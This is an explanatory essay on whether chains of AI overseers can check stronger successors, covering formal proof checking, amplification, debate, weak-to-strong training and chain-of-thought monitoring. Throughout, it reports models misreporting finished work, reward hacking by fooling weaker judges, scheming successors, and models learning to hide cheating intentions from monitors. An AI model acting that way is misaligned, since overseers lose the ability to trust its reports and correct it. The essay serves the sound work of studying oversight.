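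Reading the statement can be a large job. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Lean's standard library. For the Riemann proof, the library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so the proof's author could not have chosen a convenient one. When a proof comes from a source that might be malicious, Lean's manual recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment, then using a tool to check that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

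OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 shows how these checks work in practice. The company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results had a complete formal proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that 290 results had Lean code, but that for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried overseer could easily have assumed that any result with Lean code had been proved.

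The checking software can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's core and other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. In response, researchers ran several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its own correctness. An uneven gain can matter even here, because a successor that suddenly improved at exploiting software would put more pressure on these defences.

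A proof can also be checked without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, though one reader got a clearer version of a paper by asking Claude. An overseer can do without a clear explanation if it only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it needs to understand what the theorem means to decide whether the theorem makes the next AI safe.

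### Safety assessments that mislead without deceit

Much of the research that a chain depends on has no equivalent of Lean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the chain as a sequence of agents. Copies of Agent N work with people on ways to align Agent N+1. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. As in Clymer's version, the hope is that small gaps between agents keep each step within the current agent's ability.

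Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They also set aside the possibility that the agents fail to find a way to align the next agent and report that failure. They worry instead that everyone involved could sincerely believe a safety assessment that is badly wrong.

They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed.

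One such task is deciding what a safety test shows. A developer can't test a new AI by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can learn from the results about the new AI. An overseer could run every experiment correctly and still misjudge what the results show about the new AI.

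Another is combining evidence. Suppose people initially see a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Agent N then writes ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the new agent is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1. But if all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they may provide no more evidence than a single result, in which case the odds rise only to 8 to 1. The chance of scheming is then 11% instead of about 0.02%, even though no paper contains a mistake. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

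Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers will find 100 of the 200 errors. If training eliminates the first kind, they will find only 10 of the remaining 100. The agent will look ten times as reliable, though its errors will have fallen only by half.

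AI agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later, the argument that a successor is safe may depend on concepts that people can't follow at all.

Most sciences recover from errors like these. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get this chance, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned AI already in use.

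The paper presents an argument but no new experiment, so it doesn't establish how often safety assessments would be wrong. It cites evidence that current models misreport their work. For example, 29% of GPT-5.5 samples contained a false claim to have finished an impossible coding task. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

In a footnote, they also mention a requirement that makes the chain harder to extend. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment has to include an estimate of whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Showing that Agent N+1 is honest isn't enough, because an honest agent could still produce research that nobody can evaluate.

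### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he classifies the work differently. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, lacks experiments and formal proofs, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in conceptual research.

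He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people are fairly good at judging. If AIs can safely do a huge amount of this research, they can use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, they could test how well debate helps people spot mistakes, or study how AIs that behave well on checkable tasks behave on tasks that nobody can check. A developer who can't fully judge the argument in a piece of conceptual research might then trust it because of what the developer knows about the AI that wrote it.

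He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do research in biology or physics need ways to tell good work from bad and will spend a lot to develop them. But mistakes in other fields usually do less harm, and companies could develop these methods too late if AI research accelerates first.

Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm whether good behaviour carries over to tasks nobody can evaluate. They suggest practising on problems whose answers are known but hidden from the overseer. For example, non-experts could use AI help to judge work in a field that experts understand, or an agent could repeat a finished research project that was not in its training data. The experts' verdict or the project's known result would show whether the oversight method worked. These exercises could expose a bad method, but success would be weaker evidence that the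 method works in fields that have no experts yet.

The disagreement is mainly about how much of the final decision to trust a successor is normal science. Running an honesty test clearly counts as normal science. Deciding that a successor that passes will also behave well with far more power is much closer to conceptual research, which Carlsmith agrees is harder to evaluate. He is optimistic about making that decision with better tools and more evidence, and this seems reasonable as long as the tests themselves remain trustworthy.

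### A narrower premise

The premise that a slightly weaker overseer can check its successor well enough can still hold in a field the overseer does not understand. If a proof checker can verify the work, even an enormous capability gap may be harmless. If the work can be tried safely and the result is visible, the overseer can approve something it could not have invented or predicted.

For fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the premise is doubtful even when the overseer is as capable as its successor. Equally capable human experts disagree about philosophy, and an exact copy of the successor would share its blind spots. New concepts make this worse because the overseer may not know which question to ask. Models also already do worse on open-ended tasks than on ones with clear answers. Smaller capability steps could give each overseer less to learn, but there would still be no test of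 whether the work is right.

A developer could respond by accepting only work that someone can check. For example, it could use a successor to prove theorems and reject anything without a formal proof. This would be valuable and require little trust in the successor. But it would not extend the chain of overseers, because the next link must be an AI that can judge whether its own successor is trustworthy, and nobody can yet state that judgement as a theorem.

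## Making the overseer stronger than the model it checks

The small-gap premise concerns the difference in capability between one copy of the overseer and one copy of its successor, but a developer can run a thousand copies of the overseer, give them a week to examine an hour of the successor's work, connect them to software tools and put human experts in charge. Safety researchers call this amplification. If the amplified overseer is at least as capable as the successor, the chain no longer depends on a weaker overseer checking a stronger model.

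For this reply to work, amplification has to close the relevant gap and not only the general one.

### Capability amplification

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2016. He starts with a policy A, which is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as an AI that answers questions. The amplified policy A⁺ is whatever people can achieve within a time limit using A and any other tools they have.

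Suppose someone wants to know whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and A doesn't know. The person asks how to measure solubility, and A says to measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. A also says that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A had the necessary facts but had not put them together.

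Christiano gives two reasons why this should be easier than building a good policy from scratch. People start from a policy that is only slightly weaker than the one they want, and A⁺ can be very inefficient. If A takes a second to answer and A⁺ can take a day, people can consult A tens of thousands of times per answer. A⁺ is too slow for everyday use, so the developer uses it to train a new, fast AI that is better than A, then amplifies the new AI to train the next one. The overseer at each step is therefore A⁺ rather than A, and the hope is that it stays smarter than the AI it trains.

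In the simplest scheme, one copy of A writes a hint for another copy. In more elaborate schemes, a lead copy sends questions to other copies, which can call on more copies, share a large memory and run programs.

Christiano calls a policy C reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of intermediate policies leads from A to C. If ability were a single score and amplification always added 10 points, a chain starting at 50 could reach 60, then 70, and so on without limit.

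### Obstructions

Christiano also described how such a chain could get stuck at an obstruction. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, where nobody can amplify a lower-group policy into one at least as good as any upper-group policy. A chain that starts in the lower group therefore stays there.

His simplest example is a person whose brain contains a random yes-or-no answer for every possible sequence of 0s and 1s. The only way to get an answer is to read the sequence to this person, one digit per second. A procedure that lasts *N* seconds can collect answers for sequences of up to *N* digits, but not for any sequence of *N* + 1 digits. Extra copies of the AI don't help, because the answers are random, so the answers for short sequences contain no information about the answers for longer ones.

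How much this matters depends on what the answers are about. If they are arbitrary, nobody loses anything by not knowing them. If they describe the person's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an AI without them could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes and stay in control. He considers the loss worst if the answers help predict the world, because an AI that has this knowledge would outcompete one that doesn't, and amplification could never supply it.

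In a second example, which is closer to an overseer's work, a team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and has never seen calculus. Perhaps no member could learn enough in a day to understand the theory. Each would then understand only a fragment of it, yet together they would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. The obstacle that interested him most was a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand.

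So his framework already contains the objection from uneven abilities. Suppose that understanding a new kind of sabotage takes 25 hours of study and each copy of the overseer can study for only 24. Each copy falls just 4% short, but even a million copies can't make up the difference unless they find a way to shorten the lesson. If the successor learned the concept during training, it has overcome an obstruction that still keeps the amplified overseer from understanding the sabotage.

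### "No better than" and "at least as good as"

A reader of Christiano's proposal noticed that it describes the chain in two non-equivalent ways. The definition of reachability requires the amplified overseer to be at least as good as the next AI. The restatement of that definition requires only that the next AI be no better than the amplified overseer.

On a single scale, saying that the successor is no better than the overseer is the same as saying that the overseer is at least as good as the successor. The two claims can differ under Christiano's definition, which counts one policy as at least as good as another only if people would be at least as happy with it in every situation likely to arise. This definition gives a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose the amplified overseer scores 95 at programming and 60 at judging arguments, and the successor scores 90 and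 80. The successor is no better than the overseer, because it is worse at programming, but the overseer isn't at least as good as the successor, because it is worse at judging arguments.

The weaker condition is almost worthless when there are many abilities. If a successor has an independent 95% chance of being ahead on each of 100 abilities, it will be ahead on all of them only 0.6% of the time. The other 99.4% of the time, it would count as no better than its overseer, despite leading on about 95 abilities. The reader therefore suggested requiring the amplified overseer to be at least as good as the successor, which rules out a hidden lead on any ability.

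Another reader suggested comparing policies by their average performance over the situations people expect. This makes every pair comparable, but the reader conceded that the guarantee is much weaker. Averaging also brings back the problem with the general gap.

A further comment pointed out that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. For example, a model that is mediocre alone but good at asking for help could make a stronger team than a brilliant model that never asks. A developer therefore has to test the amplified overseers themselves rather than rely on the scores of single copies.

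### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a crowd of short-lived copies could invent something that none of them understood. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. Each copy would run for at most a day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and be clever enough to learn algebra by evening.

The method uses information about how the slope of a network's error changes, without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no everyday equivalent. People can picture a single second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone who didn't understand the mathematics use this method in a design.

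He also argued that success could be dangerous. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and arranges Chinese characters by following written rules. The room gives fluent answers, but the person inside could not use it to order a dish they wanted. Similarly, copies of an honest overseer might carry out a calculation that none of them understood. Their honesty would not affect the result, because no copy could tell whether the calculation served a good or bad purpose.

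Christiano replied that an AI goes wrong because particular optimisation pressures cause it to. His plan is to start with agents free of such pressures, combine them without adding new ones, and repeat. He said he was not assuming that honest parts always make an honest whole. He agreed that aligned agents could still end up running a misaligned process, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

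He thought the remaining disagreement was mainly about whether people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. Some skills look hard to divide because the people who have them can't explain what they do. For example, an investigator who senses that a story is false may be unable to write down the steps for a team of assistants to follow.

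### More attempts and more votes

Trying a task many times is the easiest kind of amplification to study. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that at least one attempt is correct from the ability to identify the correct one. They had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. AI critics then rejected weak attempts and compared the rest in pairs, choosing a correct solution on 76.4% of tasks.

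That equals the score reported for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, on the same tasks, which is good evidence that amplification can lift a weaker model to the level of a stronger one. But going from eight attempts to sixteen raised the best possible score only from 79.0% to 79.2%. In 89% of the tasks that the amplified system failed, none of its eight attempts was correct, so even a perfect judge could not have picked a correct one.

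If a model has probability *q* of solving a task on each independent attempt, it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. This shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, unless *q* is zero. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 80 that the model solves half the time and 20 that it can never solve. With one attempt at each task, it solves 40 on average. With eight attempts it solves nearly 80, and with a million it still solves only 80. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the other 20 blind spots, and this form of amplification can't overcome them. In oversight, a blind spot would be a flaw that no copy of the overseer ever flags.

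Voting is similarly limited, because it improves accuracy only when each copy is right more than half the time. If the copies judge independently and each has a 60% chance of a correct verdict, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If that chance drops to 40% because the successor's work is misleading, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Real copies share many mistakes, so their votes are far from independent and the gains are smaller.

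Whether strengthening the overseer helps depends on the subject. On hard problems in language reasoning, the AI judges in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues did worse than guessing, so adding more votes would tend to confirm the wrong verdict. On hard knowledge questions, judges that were better at solving the problems were no better at checking them. The judges often worked out their own answer first and compared it with the one they had to check, a method that isn't reliable on problems the judge can't solve. On hard problems, when judges rejected a correct solution, their own answer contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

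Giving judges better evidence can help where adding more votes would not. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let another model's judges read the surrounding code, the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same attempts. Combining different kinds of judge also helps. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined many weak checkers, and a system built from 8-billion-parameter models came within 1.6% of a majority vote among answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

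### Borrowing the successor's abilities through debate

If the overseer lacks an ability the successor has, the developer can use another copy of the successor as a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and the visual reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The last column of the table below gives the effect of adding the critic, in points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

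| Task | Model judged (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | No clear effect |
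| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | No clear effect |

The first row is especially relevant because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are consecutive models from one company. The older model solved fewer than half as many puzzles as its successor, yet a critic's help made it much better at judging the successor's answers. The size of the gap in solving ability did not determine where debate worked.

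The result seems to have depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two cases without a clear effect, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also became less careful when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% after reading a critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of the results as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of models.

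Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three successful cases, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's. That is reassuring if the critic is honest, but if the critic is a copy of a deceptive successor, the overseer is relying on the system it is supposed to check.

Training can reward a critic for exposing mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it, much as a successor would overtake its overseer during training. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy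 fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate raised the peak by only about 2 points, but the model held that level through many further training steps. This stability matters more on tasks without an answer key to show when training should stop. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round in which the model answered its critic made up for this.

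Debate also gave the stronger model a new way to fool the judge. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think exploitation of the judge is probably the normal outcome unless developers restrict the debaters, although a short word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

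### Debate on unfamiliar facts

Puzzles, programs and mathematics have definite answers that a judge can partly check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and each human judge read one debate. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

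The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one side produced no improvement. Guessing would give 50%, so people were still unreliable after a debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to fall from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not produce a significant improvement under any of the voting or discussion rules. When the panel members were all the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A developer who wants to strengthen an overseer may therefore do better to add different models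 than more copies of the same one.

The best format also depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened that of the stronger ones. A developer who tuned the procedure for one overseer would therefore have to test it again for the next. There is also a risk that two advisers would agree too easily if they shared a blind spot or were both trying to mislead the judge.

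### Dividing a judgement into facts

*FormalJudge*, which uses formal checks to let small judges oversee much larger agents, applies Christiano's idea of dividing up the work. A language model splits an instruction into simple facts and finds each one in the record of an agent's work. The model then uses a formal language to write the rules that connect these facts, and a separate program called a solver checks whether the rules hold.

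Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if it books a flight, to start the hotel stay on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver finds that the dates break the rule. A model reading the whole record at once could easily overlook the one-day mismatch.

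In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the work of seven agents. These are its average accuracies with different kinds of help:

| What the judge looks for | No help | Step-by-step reasoning | Organised records | Its own Python checks | Formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 59% | 65% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken instructions | 66% | 66% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 67% | 74% | 75% | 94% |

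Asking the judge to reason step by step made almost no difference. Formal checks improved accuracy on all three jobs, but by 28 points for detecting fabricated results and only 9 for detecting broken instructions. A developer who tested them on fabrication alone would greatly overestimate their value for other kinds of oversight.

In the tests that paired judges and agents of different sizes, ordinary judges' accuracy at spotting fabrication fell from 78–85% with the smallest agents to 62–71% with the largest, while accuracy with formal checks stayed between 91% and 96%. The solver receives only the extracted facts, so a persuasive explanation from the agent can't influence it.

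Most of the remaining errors occurred when the language model chose or extracted those facts. A majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 decided which verdicts counted as correct, so a deception that fooled most of them would have counted as honest work.

*FormalJudge* also sent the results of its checks back to the agents, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's safety score from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision. This feedback helps an agent that is trying to behave well, but it would also show a deceptive agent exactly which conditions its work has to appear to meet.

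### Which gaps amplification closes

Amplification works best when the overseer already has the missing ability in an unreliable or scattered form. For example, GPT-5.4 nano could sometimes repair the software, and Christiano's policy A knew the solubility of salt and of sugar. Giving the overseer more time and running more copies of it makes its occasional successes dependable. If the overseer never has the right idea, the developer needs to get it from another source, such as a tool, a person or another model.

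Sometimes only the successor itself can supply the capability the overseer needs. Debate can then work very well, as it did for Opus 4.5, but it requires copies of the successor to oppose each other sincerely. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy even when the model was prompted to misbehave. This is encouraging, but prompting is a milder test than using a model that doesn't mention its copies' flaws, to help them pass inspection.

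Amplification can also make an overseer look safer than it is. In the two-step chain modelled earlier, with a general gap of 400 points, increasing the overseer's advantage at detecting deception from 200 to 400 points raises the chance of success from 25% to 58%. If the same effort makes the overseer a far better programmer but no better at detecting deception, the chance stays at 25%, even though the overseer's score on a general benchmark would improve greatly.

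A developer can test for this by planting known flaws in a successor's work and counting how many the overseer finds with and without each kind of help. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar check before anyone relies on debate, to see whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new successor and each kind of flaw, and can only plant flaws that somebody has already thought of.

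## Supervising across a wide gap

The objection to the chain depends on the assumption that an overseer fails once its successor is far ahead in the abilities that matter. If some kind of oversight worked across a wide gap, a sudden jump in one ability would be much less serious. Researchers have tried to achieve this by relying on a strong model to learn the intended behavior from flawed labels, and by giving the overseer access to the model's reasoning and internals. The size of the gap may also matter less than whether the overseer has reached a certain level of competence.

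### Learning from a worse teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether a strong model could learn from a much weaker one, with the weak model standing in for a human overseer. For each task they followed three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. The labels included its mistakes.
2. They trained a larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

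Researchers hoped that the larger model would already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some information about whether the code does what the user asked. Flawed labels might then show the model what its trainers want, even if the labels couldn't teach it the skill. When a strong model trained this way outperforms its supervisor, researchers call the effect weak-to-strong generalization.

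The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (larger model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (larger model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the larger model gets 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, and it would get 90% after training on correct answers. The larger model gained 15 of a possible 30 percentage points over its supervisor, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the larger model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

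The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered | As the larger model grew, with the same supervisor | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even at very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest models | Recovery rose | Small improvement |
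| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Recovery fell | Clear improvement |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Recovery stayed low | No improvement |

The last column describes an early test of a chain. Burns and colleagues trained two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the one before, instead of training the largest model directly on the weak model's labels. This helped most in chess, where supervision got worse as the gap widened. On the language tests a wider gap did no harm, so smaller steps had little room to help.

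The third task is the closest to an overseer's job. To steer chatbot training, developers use models that predict people's preferences, and these models have to judge answers of every kind. Recovery was poor even when the two models were close in size, so a small gap was not enough to make supervision work.

Simple changes to training helped a lot on some tasks. On the language tests, Burns and colleagues rewarded the larger model for making confident predictions even when it disagreed with its supervisor. When the smallest model supervised the largest, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the preference task, they first trained the larger model to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, which raised recovery by 10 to 20 points.

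PGR is a fraction of the gap, so it can rise even while more of the model's ability goes unrecovered. If the supervisor scores 60% and the larger model could score 70%, a PGR of 50% leaves 5 points unrecovered. If the next model could score 96% with the same supervisor, a PGR of 80% leaves 7.2 points unrecovered.

### What later work has added

A strong model that trains for too long on weak labels starts to copy their mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw this at wide capability gaps, where accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains why an intermediate number of weak labels can work best, and cites a large study of language models in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the gains. A developer who has the correct answers can tell when to stop training, but an overseer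 checking work beyond its own ability doesn't have them and may not notice that it has passed the best point.

Unfamiliar situations are a bigger threat. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain training on weak labels fails when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples, often leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. This is a serious problem for the chain, since each successor is supposed to do work that earlier models could not.

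*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses one cause mathematically. Suppose a weak model learns to recognise waterbirds from photographs in which nearly all of them are near water. It may rely on the background and call a duck in a field a land bird. If exceptions like the duck are as common in the photographs the weak model labels as in those it learned from, a strong model trained on enough of those labels will outperform it. If they are more or less common, the strong model can fail to improve on the weak one even with unlimited labels.

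Both papers also offer remedies. Jeon and colleagues train the strong model on labels from several weak models and let it learn how much weight to give each. On unfamiliar tasks this beat the alternatives by over 30%. A developer with several trusted older models could use them the same way, especially if they make different mistakes.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for the chain. It uses the weak model's internal states to predict which of that model's labels are right, and trains the strong model only on the labels that seem trustworthy. The strong model then teaches the next one. This chain did better than training the strongest model directly on the original weak labels, and the gains accumulated with each step. The predictor works on new examples from the same field, which is an easier test than a new field.

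### A student with its own aims

These experiments tested only whether weak labels would bring out the models' existing ability to classify sentences, pick chess moves or recognise images. None of these tasks gave the models an incentive to mislead their supervisors.

A successor with aims of its own could learn one of several rules that fit the same labels:

- Give the right answer.
- Give the answer the overseer would give.
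- Give the right answer except where a wrong one would serve some other aim and nobody is likely to notice.

The PGR distinguishes the first rule from the second, because a model that copies its supervisor recovers none of the gap, but it hardly distinguishes the first from the third. If the model saw a worthwhile opportunity in one case in 10,000, its measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and not at all if the test contained no such opportunity.

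Burns and colleagues treat their experiments as an analogy and give two reasons the results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so imitating a human supervisor may be easier for them than imitating a small model was for the models in the experiments. Second, the pretraining text contained human answers to many of the tasks, whereas no text would contain superhuman knowledge. They began to address the second problem by testing an image model pretrained without labels. When trained on labels produced by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the model still did much better than AlexNet.

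Weak-to-strong generalization therefore does not solve the overseer's problem if the successor's main advantage is in deception. Yang and colleagues' experiments with conflicting goals also suggest this, since strong models went wrong where their weak supervisors lacked knowledge.

It could still help indirectly. A developer might take a successor's pretrained model, before any training that could give it aims, and use weak labels to train it to detect deception. Burns and colleagues hope for something like this when they suggest building superhuman safety classifiers. The overseer would then gain detection skill from the same pretraining that made the successor more capable. This would work only if the pretrained model had no hidden aims and recovery on judgement tasks were much higher than 10%.

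### Reading the successor's reasoning

A poor poker player who can see the other player's cards will beat a much better one. An overseer has a similar advantage because most current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a developer can read it.

In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how much this text reveals. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it flags by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure to track models through training.

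Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power.

A weak monitor watching a strong model also did better when it could reason for longer. It did better still when it could read the strong model's reasoning, and each increase in the monitor's own effort then brought a larger improvement, which is good evidence for the reply.

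Access removes only part of the difference in ability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares real monitors with an ideal one that is given an exact description of how the model's reasoning leads to its actions. From the task and the reasoning, the ideal monitor works out every action the model might take and how likely each is to be bad. Suppose a real monitor is right 70% of the time when it sees only the task and 85% when it also reads the reasoning, while the ideal monitor is right 95% of the time. Reading the reasoning adds 15 percentage points, and the real monitor's own limitations account for the remaining 10-point gap.

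The reasoning also has to be readable and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring it on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models tested scored well on both when solving hard problems. But the scores describe what models do by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

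### Teaching a model not to mention its shortcuts

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, tested penalising models for planning to cheat. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Reading the model's reasoning caught far more reward hacking than watching its actions alone. But when training directly penalised the reasoning, models could quickly learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi concludes that developers should never train on the reasoning in this way, since even a little pressure seems to be too much.

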